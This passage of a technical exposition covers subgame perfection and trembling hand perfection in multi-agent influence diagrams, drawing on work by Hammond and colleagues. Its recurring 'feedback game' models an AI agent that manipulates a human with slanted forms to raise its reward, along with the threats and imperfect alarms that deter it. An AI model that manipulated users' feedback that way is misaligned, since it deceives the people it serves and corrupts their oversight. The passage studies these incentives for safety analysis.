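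Taxi 2 has four pure decision rules, and three of them each appear in some pure Nash equilibrium. The fourth, following Taxi 1 to whichever hotel it picks, does not, because Taxi 1 would respond by going to the expensive hotel and Taxi 2 would then gain by switching to the cheap one.

| Taxi 1 stops at | Taxi 2's rule | Payoffs | Taxi 2's choice in the two subgames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel | Go to the free hotel | 5, 3 | Best in both |
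| Cheap hotel | Always go to the expensive hotel | 3, 5 | After "expensive", it gets 2 when it could get 3 |
| Expensive hotel | Always go to the cheap hotel | 5, 3 | After "cheap", it gets 1 when it could get 5 |

Only the equilibrium in the first row is subgame perfect. Taxi 2 would prefer the one in the second row, which gives it 5, but that equilibrium depends on Taxi 2's plan to crowd into the expensive hotel even though doing so would lower its own payoff. Removing the equilibrium in the third row changes only what Taxi 2 plans to do, because the taxis park in the same places as in the first.

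Taxi 2 could plan to carry out its threat only some of the time, like the human who refuses one slanted form in three. With these payoffs, a two-thirds chance of being followed is enough to keep Taxi 1 away from the expensive hotel. No such plan is subgame perfect, because any positive probability of following lowers Taxi 2's expected payoff in that subgame.

In the feedback game, each form starts a subgame in which the human does better by giving feedback, so subgame perfection requires her to plan to give it on both forms. The agent then does better by manipulating, so the only equilibrium left is "manipulate, always give feedback".

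Hammond and colleagues (2023) observe that what counts as relevant depends on how rational the players have to be, which helps to explain why solving Taxi 2's decision separately removes its threats. Nash equilibrium only requires a rule to be optimal on average, given how often each context arises, and that frequency depends on Taxi 1's rule. If Taxi 1 always goes to the cheap hotel, "always go to the expensive hotel" is one of Taxi 2's best responses. If Taxi 1 always goes to the expensive hotel, that rule is no longer a best response, but "always go to the cheap hotel" is. By the Nash standard, then, Taxi 2's decision does rely on Taxi 1's, and the game has no proper subgame.

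Koller and Milch's version of relevance depends only on what is best once the player is in a context, not on how likely that context is. This allows Taxi 2's decision to be separated from the rest of the game, and it requires Taxi 2 to choose well even in contexts that Taxi 1 never brings about.

Subgame perfection doesn't always leave a single prediction. In another game from the 2023 paper, one warehouse robot fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. When it moves quickly, it breaks something a third of the time. A second robot sees how fast the first is moving, but not whether anything has broken, and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any damage but has a one-in-two chance of getting in the first robot's way. The expected payoffs, with the order robot's first, are:

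| | Patrol | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Move quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Move slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

The breakage is a chance node that belongs to the patrol robot's subgame because the probability of damage affects whether a patrol is worthwhile. In one Nash equilibrium, the order robot moves quickly and the patrol robot plans to patrol whether the order robot moves quickly or slowly. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect because, if the order robot moves slowly, the patrol robot gets 5 from patrolling and 6 from staying put.

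The patrol robot's only subgame perfect rule is to patrol when the order robot moves quickly and not otherwise. Against this rule, the order robot gets 2 at either speed, so moving quickly, moving slowly, and any random choice between them are each part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

### Solving a diagram backwards

A standard way to find subgame perfect equilibria in a game tree is backward induction, which starts with the last decisions and works towards the root. Koller and Milch had an algorithm that did something similar for diagrams, by working through the groups of decisions in the relevance graph. Hammond and colleagues modified it to use subgames:

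1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that uses each option with some positive probability.
2. List the subgames so that each one comes after any smaller subgames it contains.
3. Take the next subgame on the list. The decisions in any smaller subgames inside it already have their final rules, so treat them as chance nodes.
4. Solve the decisions that remain. If there is only one, find the best option in each parametrised subgame. If there are several, they rely on one another, so convert this part of the diagram into a game tree and pass it to Gambit, an established program for solving games.
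5. Fix the rules this produces and return to step 3, until the whole diagram has been solved.

In the taxi game, this takes two rounds. The first round solves Taxi 2's decision and gives the rule "go to the free hotel". This rule becomes the probability table of a chance node, and the second round compares Taxi 1's payoffs of 5 and 3.

Hammond and colleagues implemented the procedure in PyCID, an open-source Python library. It draws the relevance graph, lists the subgames and finds every subgame perfect equilibrium in pure rules. When two options are equally good, the program copies the partial solution for each and continues with both, so it can find both pure equilibria of the warehouse game. By 2023, the library could also find equilibria with randomised rules in two-player games.

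The procedure saves time by building a game tree for only one group of decisions at a time, including what the players observe at those decisions. A tree for the whole diagram would have to branch on every decision and every observed variable. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the procedure is never slower than solving an equivalent tree for the whole game, and that it is exponentially faster in many cases.

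Hammond and colleagues measured the difference in 2023 with a family of coin games. All the players simultaneously show heads or tails. The first player gets 1 if everybody shows heads and 0 otherwise. The others play matching pennies in pairs, where one player wins if the pair's coins match and the other wins if they differ. Since nobody sees anyone else's coin before choosing, the game tree has no proper subgames, and a solver has to solve the whole tree at once.

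With nine players, that tree has 512 leaves. In the diagram, each of the four pairs forms its own subgame, with a tree of only four leaves. In the solution, both players in each pair show heads or tails with equal probability. The first player then has a 1 in 256 chance of winning with heads and none with tails, so it shows heads. Solving the diagram was about a thousand times faster than solving the full tree.

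There is no such saving if every decision relies on every other, because the algorithm then has to pass the whole game to Gambit. Subgame perfection then requires no more than Nash equilibrium, because a cyclic group of decisions contains no smaller subgames. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave arbitrarily bad decision rules in contexts that have probability zero. The job market game is a single cycle, so subgame perfection does not require the firm's plan for unexpected applicants to be optimal, in the diagram or in the tree.

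### When does a subgame perfect equilibrium exist?

Backward induction only works if every subgame has an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees one in any finite game if players can use mixed policies. A player with a mixed policy chooses at random between complete plans before the game begins. In an influence diagram, however, a policy normally consists of separate decision rules, and any randomising happens independently at each decision. Game theorists call this a behavioural policy.

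Mixed and behavioural policies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who knows at each decision everything they knew and did at their earlier ones. In the diagram, each of that player's decisions has arrows from all their earlier decisions and from everything they observed at them. For every mixed policy of such a player, some behavioural policy produces the same probabilities, so a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies always exists if all the players have perfect recall.

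A weaker condition, sufficient recall, is also enough. A player has sufficient recall if the relevance graph restricted to that player's own decisions has no cycles. Hammond and colleagues show that if every player has sufficient recall, the game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. The taxi game and the feedback game meet this condition because each player makes only one decision.

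A player can have sufficient recall and still forget something. Suppose a player sees a light that is red or green and decides whether to press button A. The player then decides whether to press button B, remembering whether they pressed A but not the colour of the light. If the payoff depends only on the buttons, the colour does not matter to the second decision, so the player has sufficient recall.

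Some mixed policies are nevertheless out of reach for separate decision rules. Imagine that the player tosses a coin before the game to choose between two plans:

- On heads, press A only if the light is red, and press B only after pressing A.
- On tails, always press A and never press B.

If the light is red, the player presses A under both plans and then presses B half the time. If it is green, the player presses A only on tails, and then never presses B. A separate rule for button B cannot reproduce this, because it would need to give B a probability of one-half after a red light and zero after a green one, but in both cases the player remembers only having pressed A. The game still has an equilibrium in behavioural policies, but not every mixed policy has a behavioural equivalent.

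Without sufficient recall, there may be no equilibrium in behavioural policies. In an example that Hammond and colleagues adapt from earlier work, player 1 makes two yes-or-no choices and cannot see either one when making the other. Player 2 makes a single yes-or-no choice. Player 1 loses 2 whenever their two choices differ. When the two choices are the same, player 1 wants them to match player 2's choice, and player 2 wants them not to. A team whose two members share a payoff but cannot communicate would be in the same position as player 1.

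Player 1 cannot settle on a fixed pair of answers, because player 2 would respond to it and player 1 would then want to switch. So player 1 has to randomise, in a way that leaves player 2 with no reason to prefer either answer. This requires "yes, yes" and "no, no" to be equally likely. If player 1 says yes with probability $p$ at one decision and $q$ at the other, then

$$pq = (1-p)(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad p + q = 1$$

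The probability that player 1's two answers differ is then $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least one-half. Player 1 incurs the penalty so often that a fixed pair of matching answers would be better, and the argument returns to the case of fixed answers. With a mixed policy, player 1 can toss one coin in advance and use the result for both answers. If player 2 also chooses yes or no with equal probability, this is a Nash equilibrium.

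Subgame perfection can fail even with mixed policies. Hammond and colleagues extend the example with two more players. Player 4 sees a signal that depends on player 1's first choice and on player 3's choice, and has a payoff that depends on player 1's second choice. The arrows imply that player 4 does not rely on player 3, because player 1's two choices are independent. Player 4's decision therefore belongs to a subgame that leaves player 3 out, with one parametrised version for each thing player 3 might do.

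But the only equilibrium between players 1 and 2 has player 1 use one coin for both choices. The signal then carries information about player 1's second choice, and its meaning reverses with player 3's choice, which player 4 can't see. Player 4 would need one rule for the signal in the first version and the opposite rule in the second. No single rule is best in both, so the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies. The coin creates a dependence that the diagram does not show, and the division into subgames relied on there being no such dependence.

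Absent-mindedness is a more extreme form of forgetting, in which a player may face the same decision twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart. The standard example is a driver who wants to take a particular exit but cannot remember whether they have already passed one. Hammond and colleagues represent the driver's rule as one decision node, with a separate chance node for what happens at each exit. The driver must use the same probability of turning off at both exits, but can still drive past the first and turn off at the second.

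Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, proposes using mixed policies or two types of correlated equilibrium to solve the diagram for both forgetful and absent-minded players. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs.

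## Does the diagram rule out more threats than the game tree?

The diagram sometimes rules out more threats than the game tree, at least by the standard of subgame perfection. Hammond and colleagues proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a diagram is also one of the matching game tree, but that the reverse can fail. This can happen when a player moves without seeing an earlier event that has no bearing on their own payoff. The hidden event may leave the tree with no subgame in which to check that player's plan. An analyst can still check the plan in the diagram, because it has no arrow from the event to the player's payoff.

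### Converting one into the other

Koller and Milch's method turns a diagram into a tree by branching on the decisions and on what the players observe, in an order that follows the arrows. Several orders may be possible, so one diagram can produce several trees. Hammond and colleagues leave out any branch with probability zero, and they add that a modeller can also branch on every other chance node to preserve the diagram's full structure. The smaller tree is enough for finding equilibria. In the warehouse game, neither robot sees whether anything has broken, so the modeller can average over breakages and draw a tree with four leaves.

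Converting a game tree into a diagram needs information that the tree does not contain. In the game with two hotels, Taxi 2 has two nodes in the tree, one for each place where Taxi 1 might have stopped. A mechanical conversion could turn these into two decision nodes. A modeller who knows that both represent the same choice, where Taxi 2 parks, can merge them into one. Hammond and colleagues use the term "intervention set" for a group of tree nodes that represent one real-world variable. Fox notes that modellers usually know which nodes belong together when they build a model, but that this knowledge is lost once they view the game as a tree.

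All the nodes in an intervention set must have the same number of branches, and no path through the tree may pass through the set twice. Once the modeller has chosen the sets, the conversion goes as follows:

1. Treat the tree as a diagram, and draw an arrow to each node from everything that comes before it.
2. Merge the nodes in each intervention set.
3. Delete any arrow into a decision from something the player does not observe there.
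4. Split the leaves into utility nodes for the individual players, and fill in the tables from the tree.

This gives exactly one diagram for each choice of sets. A modeller who does not know which nodes belong together can put each in its own set. The diagram still represents the game correctly, but it may be larger than necessary.

### Which equilibria carry over?

A diagram and a tree are equivalent if each player's policies in the diagram match their strategies in the tree, and matching profiles give every player the same expected utility. Several policies can match one strategy, because a diagram can include decision contexts that never arise. For example, the tree has no branch on which a perfectly accurate camera gets Taxi 1's position wrong, so two policies that differ only in what Taxi 2 would do in that case match the same strategy.

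The 2021 definition matched whole profiles in the diagram to whole profiles in the tree. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues required a separate match for each player. This suits Nash equilibrium better, because we test for a Nash equilibrium by changing one player's policy at a time. If only whole profiles matched, a change by one player in the diagram might correspond to a change by several players in the tree.

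Both papers show that the two conversions produce equivalent games. Each information set in the tree corresponds to a decision context that can arise in the diagram, so a player's probabilities at one can be copied to the other. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the tree exactly when the matching policies are a Nash equilibrium of the diagram, because if a player could gain by deviating in one, the matching deviation would bring the same gain in the other.

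The next result is that every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram. The proof takes a subgame of the tree, collects the variables that appear in it, and shows that they meet both conditions for a subgame of the diagram:

- **Reachability.** Everything outside the subgame happened before it began. A tree subgame contains the whole of every information set it touches, so the players inside it know how play reached its starting point. Any path by which an outside variable could matter to their decisions passes through something they already know, which blocks it.
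- **Paths.** If a variable lies on a path of arrows between two variables in the subgame, it comes after the first of them. A tree subgame includes everything that follows its starting point, so it includes this variable too.

The reachability step assumes that players learn about earlier events through arrows from those events, so a perfectly reliable alarm can make the tree appear to have a subgame that the graph lacks.

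To match the payoffs, the proof fixes the outside variables at the values that lead to the start of the tree's subgame. The 2021 paper states that the payoffs are then equal. The 2023 paper adds that they may differ by a constant for each player. Suppose a player paid an entry fee before the subgame began. The tree subtracts the fee at every leaf, but the diagram's subgame may leave out the utility node that records it. The fee is the same whatever the player does next, so the difference doesn't affect anyone's choices.

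Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also subgame perfect in the tree, because it is a Nash equilibrium in all of the diagram's subgames, and these include a counterpart for every subgame of the tree. The converse does not follow. The diagram may have further subgames with no counterpart in the tree, and a subgame perfect equilibrium of the tree may not be a Nash equilibrium in one of those.

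### Where the extra subgames come from

Hammond and colleagues show this with a small change to the job market game. Suppose the firm now cares only whether a worker has a degree, not whether they are hard-working. This changes only the firm's payoffs, so the tree keeps its shape. The firm still cannot see the worker's temperament, so its information sets cut across every smaller subtree and the tree still has no proper subgame.

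In the diagram, the arrow to the firm's payoff now comes from education instead of temperament. The firm sees the worker's education and needs to know nothing else about the worker. It can therefore choose its best response to a degree without knowing which kinds of worker go to university, so its decision and payoff form a subgame. This is one of three proper subgames in the diagram. The second adds the worker's payoff, and the third contains both decisions but leaves out temperament.

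The 2021 paper has an example with four proper subgames in the diagram and none in the tree. In it, the first player sees a chance event that the second player cannot see and does not need to know about. The following illustrative story fits this description.

A baker sees whether apples or cherries are cheap this week and decides which kind of pie to bake. A café owner sees the pies but not the fruit prices, and decides whether to put them in the window. The café has already agreed to pay the baker a fixed price, so the baker's profit depends only on the fruit prices and the type of pie. The café owner's profit depends on the type of pie and whether it is in the window.

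The tree begins with the fruit prices, and the café owner cannot tell whether an apple pie comes from a week when apples were cheap. Each of the café owner's information sets therefore includes nodes from both kinds of week, and the tree has no proper subgame. Apart from versions that only add an idle payoff node, the diagram has four:

- the café owner's decision and payoff, for a given type of pie;
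- both decisions and both payoffs, for given fruit prices;
- the baker's decision and payoff, for given fruit prices;
- the fruit prices together with the baker's decision and payoff.

Hammond and colleagues find subgames like the last two more surprising, because they include the baker's decision but leave out the decision that comes after it. A subgame of a tree must contain everything below its starting node, while a subgame of a diagram only needs to contain what is relevant to its own decisions. Since the baker gets the same price wherever the café displays her pies, an analyst can work out what she should bake without knowing what the café owner will do.

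These extra subgames make the game easier to solve, but they don't remove any threats. Both kinds of week occur with positive probability, so Nash equilibrium already requires the baker to choose well in each. The diagram does rule out foolish plans the café owner might have for a pie that never arrives, but such plans can't deter the baker, because the display doesn't affect her profit. The extra subgames can remove a threat only if the second player's choice affects the first player's payoff.

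### A customer who threatens to refuse the full price

On a 2021 conference poster, Hammond and colleagues describe a game in which the diagram rules out more threats than the game tree. A taxi driver offers a customer either the full price or a discount, and the customer accepts or refuses. Only the driver knows how many journeys they have given that day. To discourage unnecessary taxis, the local council imposes a penalty of 1 on the driver if they have given too few journeys and the customer refuses. The driver has given too few journeys half the time.

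The table gives the payoffs, with the driver's first. The driver's payoff after a refusal is an average over the two kinds of day.

| | Customer accepts | Customer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 2, 1 | −½, 0 |
| Discount | 1, 2 | −½, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in pure rules:

| Driver's price | Customer's rule | Payoffs | Customer's choice after each price |
|---|---|---|---|
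| Always the discount | Accept only the discount | 1, 2 | After the full price, gets 0 when they could get 1 |
| Always the full price | Accept only the full price | 2, 1 | After the discount, gets 0 when they could get 2 |
| Always the full price | Always accept | 2, 1 | Best after both |

(The poster prints the customer's rule in the first equilibrium as accepting only the full price. With these payoffs, the driver would then charge the full price, so the rule must be the one shown here.)

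The tree starts with the number of journeys. The customer has four nodes, grouped into one information set for each price. The part of the tree where the driver is short of journeys is not a subgame, because it contains only one of the two nodes at which the customer hears the full price. No other part qualifies either, so the only subgame is the whole game. All three equilibria are therefore subgame perfect in the tree, including the one in which the customer gets a discount by bluffing.

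In the diagram, arrows run from the number of journeys to the driver's decision and the driver's payoff, but not to the customer's payoff. The customer's decision and payoff therefore form a subgame, with one version for each price. After hearing the full price, the customer gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, however many journeys the driver has given. In the diagram's only subgame perfect equilibrium, the driver charges the full price and the customer always accepts.

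The customer's bluff has the same form as the human's rule in the feedback game, "give feedback only if not manipulated". In both games, the responding player would get 1 by accepting the worse treatment and 0 by refusing it, but plans to refuse. The other player believes this and offers the better treatment. The customer's three equilibrium rules also match the human's three.

In the original feedback game, the tree also rules out the human's bluff, because she sees everything that happened before her decision. But suppose the AI agent's reward counts double in some weeks, and only the agent knows which weeks. Doubling all the agent's payoffs doesn't change which action is best for it, and the human's payoffs stay the same. But her information sets now include both kinds of week, so the tree has no proper subgame, and her bluff becomes part of a subgame perfect equilibrium of the tree, while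 the diagram still rules it out.

If the agent could not tell the weeks apart either, the result would depend on how the modeller drew the tree. Putting the type of week at the root would again leave the tree with no proper subgame. Putting it after both decisions would restore the subgames, since the human would then have a single node for each form. That order isn't possible when the agent knows the type of week before it acts, or when the driver knows the number of journeys before naming a price. Even when a modeller is free to reorder the tree, doing so doesn't always help. Fox counts six possible trees for the three-player version of the coin game, and none has a proper subgame.

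Trembling hand perfection, a stricter standard than subgame perfection, can remove the customer's bluff from the tree too. A trembling hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which every action happens by mistake with some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. If the driver charges the full price by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, a plan to refuse it lowers the customer's expected payoff by $\varepsilon$. The customer would then accept the full price as often as the rules of that game allow, so no trembling hand perfect equilibrium includes the bluff.

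Hammond and colleagues show that trembling hand perfect equilibria carry over from the tree to the diagram and back. They prove this by adding the same mistakes to both games, checking that the games are still equivalent, and then applying the result for Nash equilibrium. The diagram therefore has no advantage over the tree by this standard. The tree includes all the payoffs needed to see that the customer is bluffing, but the definition of a tree subgame depends only on the tree's shape and information sets.

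### Is the extra strength a gain?

Hammond and colleagues consider the stronger test useful because it can rule out non-credible threats that can't be ruled out using the tree's subgames. The taxi fare example supports this view. The customer does better by accepting the full price on either kind of day, so it is hard to see why not knowing which kind it is should make their threat to refuse more believable.

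But whether the diagram removes the threat depends on how the modeller draws it. The standard conversion from a tree draws an arrow to every payoff from everything that came before it. For the taxi-fare tree, this would add an arrow from the number of journeys to the customer's payoff. The arrow would have no effect, because the customer's payoff would still be the same on both kinds of day. The relevance test uses only the arrows, however, so it would now count the number of journeys as relevant to the customer.

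The driver's decision would then count as relevant too. The price would be a collider with a known value, like education in the original job market game, so the customer might learn something from it about the number of journeys. The customer's decision would no longer form a subgame by itself, and the bluff would not be ruled out. A modeller who converted the taxi-fare diagram into a tree and back would therefore lose the diagram's extra strength, even though every payoff had stayed the same. To recover that strength, the modeller would have to compare the customer's payoffs across the tree's leaves, notice that the arrow had no effect on them, and delete it.

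To leave the arrow out, the modeller must know that, for a given price and response, the customer's payoff is the same however many journeys the driver has given. Suppose this is false, because a driver who has already given enough journeys is tired, and a ride with a tired driver is worth 3 less to the customer. The customer's payoffs from accepting are then:

| | Driver not tired | Driver tired | Average |
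|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 1 | −2 | −½ |
| Discount | 2 | −1 | ½ |

It is still a Nash equilibrium for the driver to always offer the discount and the customer to accept only the discount. Refusing the full price is now reasonable, because if the customer thinks a driver who asks for it is as likely to be tired as not, accepting brings −½ on average and refusing brings 0.

A modeller who left out the arrow and used the payoffs for a driver who isn't tired would reject this plan as an empty threat, even though it is a sensible equilibrium. The modeller would instead predict that the driver charges the full price and the customer always accepts. That isn't even a Nash equilibrium of the real game, because the customer would do better by refusing.

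Putting the averages in the table would not solve the problem in general. Accepting the full price would be worth 1 to the customer if only rested drivers charged it, but −2 if only tired drivers did. The customer needs to know the driver's pricing rule, so the analyst has to solve the two decisions together. A correct diagram would show this by having no proper subgame.

The same applies to the feedback game with private information. Leaving out an arrow from what the agent knows to the human's payoff means assuming that this information does not affect what her feedback is worth to her. That is plausible if the agent only knows that its own reward counts double this week, but much less plausible if it knows how badly a particular form will distort her answers.

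An unnecessary arrow into a payoff does less harm than a missing one, which can change the game itself. The unnecessary arrow leaves the game and its Nash equilibria unchanged, and at worst allows some empty threats to survive. A modeller who is unsure whether a hidden event matters can therefore solve the game with the arrow and then again without it. If the payoffs in the tables don't vary with the event, any equilibrium ruled out only in the second solution is ruled out because of the assumption that the event doesn't matter.

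A finite game tree always has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium if players can use mixed policies. The diagram's stronger test may leave none if some player lacks sufficient recall, as in the four-player game with the coin toss. This problem does not arise in the taxi-fare game because the customer and the driver each make only one decision.

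## What happens when the human cannot see the manipulation clearly?

So far, the human in the feedback game has known which form the AI agent sent. A real user might not notice that a question is leading, or might have only an unreliable warning. When the human can't see the agent's move clearly, the game often has no proper subgames to check, so the analyst needs a stricter standard than subgame perfection.

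The variants below keep the payoffs of the original game. If the human gives feedback, the agent gets 2 and she gets 3 for an even-handed form, while the agent gets 3 and she gets $v$ for a slanted one. If she refuses, both get 0. The results are calculated from the published definitions, not taken from a published study.

### When she sees nothing

If she cannot tell a slanted form from an even-handed one, the diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision to hers. She then has one decision context instead of two, so her decision rule is a single probability of giving feedback.

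Removing this arrow makes her rely on the agent. Her observation of the form had blocked the path from the agent's decision rule to her payoff, but now that path is open. The agent already relied on her, so the relevance graph now has an arrow in each direction, as in the job market game.

Any subgame that contains one of the two decisions must therefore contain the other, along with both payoffs. The diagram has no proper subgame in which anybody makes a decision, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The same is true in the game tree, because the human's two nodes share an information set. In *Lecture 2*, slides for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) calls subgame perfection too permissive in most games with imperfect information, because they have few or no proper subgames.

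When $v = 1$, the human does better to give feedback whatever the agent does. If the agent manipulates with probability $p$, giving feedback brings her $3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p$, which is at least 1, and refusing brings her 0. So in the only Nash equilibrium, she gives feedback and the agent manipulates. The agent gets 3 and she gets 1, as in the subgame perfect equilibrium of the original game. The equilibrium with the bluff no longer exists because she can no longer plan a different response to a slanted form.

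When $v = -1$, giving feedback gives her an expected payoff of $3(1-p) - p = 3 - 4p$, so she prefers to refuse when $p > 3/4$. If she gave feedback with any positive probability, the agent would do better by manipulating, because feedback on a slanted form is worth 3 to it instead of 2. But if the agent always manipulated, she would refuse. She therefore always refuses in every Nash equilibrium, and the agent manipulates with probability at least 3/4.

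Hiding the manipulation hurts the agent as well as the human, since both end up with 0. If the human could see the form, her threat to refuse a slanted one would be credible at $v = -1$, and the subgame perfect equilibrium would give the agent 2 and her 3.

The agent can manipulate with any probability from 3/4 to 1 only because the human never gives feedback, which makes the agent's two actions equally good. If there were any chance of her filling in the feedback form by accident, the agent would have a reason to manipulate every time.

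### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Selten's stronger standard, trembling hand perfection, uses this idea. Each player must be choosing well even if the others occasionally make mistakes. Hammond and colleagues define it for diagrams by giving every action $d$ in every decision context $\mathrm{pa}_D$ a small minimum probability:

$$\pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) \geq \epsilon^{d}_{\mathrm{pa}_D} > 0$$

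These minimums turn the original game into a perturbed game, in which no player can rule out any action. The trembling hand perfect equilibria are the limits of the perturbed games' Nash equilibria as the minimums shrink to zero.

Their example is a cyber-war between two governments. Each government's security agency uses an algorithm that decides whether to attack the other agency, and neither sees the other's choice first. If both attack, both suffer some damage. If only one attacks, the defender suffers much more, but the attacker never gains much. The following payoffs are illustrative and produce the same equilibria as the published example:

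| | Agency 2 attacks | Agency 2 does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 attacks | −2, −2 | 0, −5 |
| Agency 1 does not attack | −5, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each decision relies on the other, so there is no proper subgame. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agencies attack and one in which neither does. In the peaceful equilibrium, an agency that switched to attacking would still get 0, so it has no reason to switch.

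Now suppose agency 1 plans not to attack but attacks by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Agency 2 expects $-2\varepsilon$ if it attacks and $-5\varepsilon$ if it does not, so it attacks. The same reasoning applies to agency 1, so peace is no longer an equilibrium when such mistakes are possible. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because attacking remains the better choice when the other side occasionally fails to attack. It is the only trembling hand perfect equilibrium, although both agencies would prefer peace.

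The peaceful equilibrium contains no threat, since the agencies choose without seeing each other's moves. It fails because attacking is just as good as holding back against a peaceful opponent and better against a hostile one. Holding back is therefore weakly dominated, and Hammond and colleagues note that in two-player games trembling hand perfection removes all weakly dominated policies. If an unprovoked attack lowered the attacker's payoff by 0.1, holding back would be strictly better against a peaceful opponent, and peace would survive sufficiently small mistakes. If the attack raised the payoff by 0.1, peace wouldn't be a Nash equilibrium.

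A tie also explains why the warehouse game in the 2023 paper has so many subgame perfect equilibria. The patrol robot patrols only if the order robot moves quickly, and the order robot then gets 2 at either speed. Hammond and colleagues show that mistakes break this tie. The order robot gets $2 + 2\varepsilon$ from moving quickly if the patrol robot sometimes forgets to patrol when it should, and $2 - \varepsilon'$ from moving slowly if the patrol robot sometimes patrols when it shouldn't. Moving quickly is therefore the order robot's only optimal choice when these mistakes are possible.

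The feedback game with unseen manipulation and $v = -1$ works the same way. If the human fills in the form by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent gets $3\varepsilon$ by manipulating and $2\varepsilon$ by behaving well. So it manipulates as often as the perturbed game allows, and the human still prefers to refuse. Among the equilibria where the agent manipulates at least three-quarters of the time, only the one where it always manipulates is trembling hand perfect.

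For the games that follow, it matters that the definition lets players make different mistakes in different decision contexts, and that a mistake in one context doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. A trembling hand perfect equilibrium is always subgame perfect when mistakes at each information set are independent, but Wolitzky explains that it need not be if a player's mistakes at different points in a tree can be correlated.

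An equilibrium needs to survive only one pattern of vanishing mistakes, not all of them. Wolitzky gives an example that shows why requiring all of them would be too demanding. Player 1 has one action that is always best, and player 2 gets 2 from either response to it. Player 1 can also make two kinds of mistake, and each makes a different response better for player 2. Player 2's best response therefore depends on how likely each mistake is relative to the other, so no equilibrium survives every pattern. A finite game with mixed policies always has an equilibrium that survives at least one pattern.

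### An alarm that is never wrong

Suppose the human cannot see the form's slant but has software that sounds an alarm for 80% of slanted forms and never for even-handed ones. In the diagram, the alarm is a chance node with an arrow from the agent's decision and another to the human's.

Let $v = 1$, and suppose she plans to refuse only when the alarm sounds. The agent gets 2 by behaving well. If it manipulates, it gets 3 only when the alarm misses the slant, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. So it behaves well, the alarm never sounds, and she gets 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it would still be one if the alarm caught only one slanted form in three.

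Her threat to refuse feedback is empty, because if the alarm did sound, she would know that the form was slanted, and she would get 1 by giving feedback and 0 by refusing. But she observes the alarm, not the agent's decision, so the path from that decision to her payoff is still open and the relevance graph is cyclic. The diagram therefore has no proper subgame in which to check the threat, and the equilibrium that relies on it is subgame perfect in the diagram.

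The game tree can give a different answer. The 2021 conversion from diagram to tree deletes branches with probability zero, including the one where an alarm follows an even-handed form. The human then hears an alarm at only one node. That node is alone in its information set, so it starts a proper subgame. She should give feedback in that subgame, so the tree rules out her threat.

This is an exception to the published result that the diagram's subgame perfect equilibria are also subgame perfect in the tree. The 2021 proof assumes that players learn about earlier moves through arrows from those moves. Here there is no such arrow, but the human still knows that the agent manipulated because she infers it from the alarm.

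The 2023 paper allows payoffs to differ by a constant, but this does not help, because the diagram has no separate subgame whose payoffs could be compared. The exception therefore applies to any conversion that deletes impossible branches. If the modeller keeps the branch and gives it probability zero, the human has two nodes at which she hears an alarm. These nodes share an information set, so the subgame disappears and the tree agrees with the diagram again.

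Converting this tree back into a diagram doesn't cause the same problem. The 2021 procedure can merge two information sets into one decision node only if the player has the same knowledge at both. The human knows the agent's move after an alarm but not after silence, so she gets two decision nodes. The alarm node has an arrow from the agent's decision and forms a subgame with its own payoff node.

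Trembling hand perfection avoids the disagreement. If the agent sends a slanted form by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the alarm sounds with probability $0.8\varepsilon$, and refusing after an alarm lowers the human's expected payoff by $0.8\varepsilon$. She therefore gives feedback after an alarm as often as the perturbed game allows. She also gives feedback when the alarm is silent, because feedback is worth either 3 or 1 to her. The agent therefore manipulates in the diagram and in both versions of the tree.

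### What false alarms change

Suppose the alarm also sounds for 10% of even-handed forms. If $v = 1$ and the human refuses after every alarm, the agent still gets more from an even-handed form (0.9 × 2 = 1.8) than from manipulating (0.6). But the human has to carry out her threat on one even-handed form in ten, which leaves her with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. She could get 3 by ignoring the alarm.

Her plan is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because alarm and silence both occur with positive probability whatever the agent does, and giving feedback is better for her in either case. The only Nash equilibrium is for her to give feedback every time and for the agent to manipulate. False alarms have the same effect as the agent's mistakes in a perturbed game, since she sometimes has to carry out a threat that she previously never had to carry out, which lowers her expected utility.

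Any positive rate of false alarms removes the equilibrium, assuming she responds to even tiny losses. With a 1% false-alarm rate, refusing after every alarm would lower her average payoff by only 0.03. Hammond and colleagues mention approximate equilibria, in which players tolerate losses below some threshold. If she tolerated a loss of 0.03, her threat could still deter the agent.

The human has a better reason to refuse when $v = -1$. If there are no false alarms, an alarm proves that the form is slanted, so refusing after one is the better choice and her threat to refuse is credible. There is an equilibrium in which the agent never manipulates.

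With 10% false alarms, that equilibrium is impossible. If the agent never manipulated, every alarm would be false, so the human would ignore them, and the agent would gain by manipulating. If the agent always manipulated, she would refuse every form. In any equilibrium where she sometimes gives feedback, the agent must therefore choose at random whether to manipulate.

She is indifferent after an alarm if she thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the form is slanted, which means odds of 3 to 1. An alarm is eight times as likely after a slanted form as after an even-handed one, so

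$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.1\,(1-p)} = 3, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{3}{11}$$

Let $s$ be the share of alarms after which she refuses. The agent is indifferent when behaving well and manipulating bring it the same payoff:

$$2(1 - 0.1s) = 3(1 - 0.8s), \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{5}{11}$$

When there is no alarm, the probability that the form is slanted is only 1/13, so she gives feedback. In this equilibrium the agent manipulates about 27% of the time, she refuses after about 45% of alarms, and each has an expected payoff of 21/11, or about 1.91.

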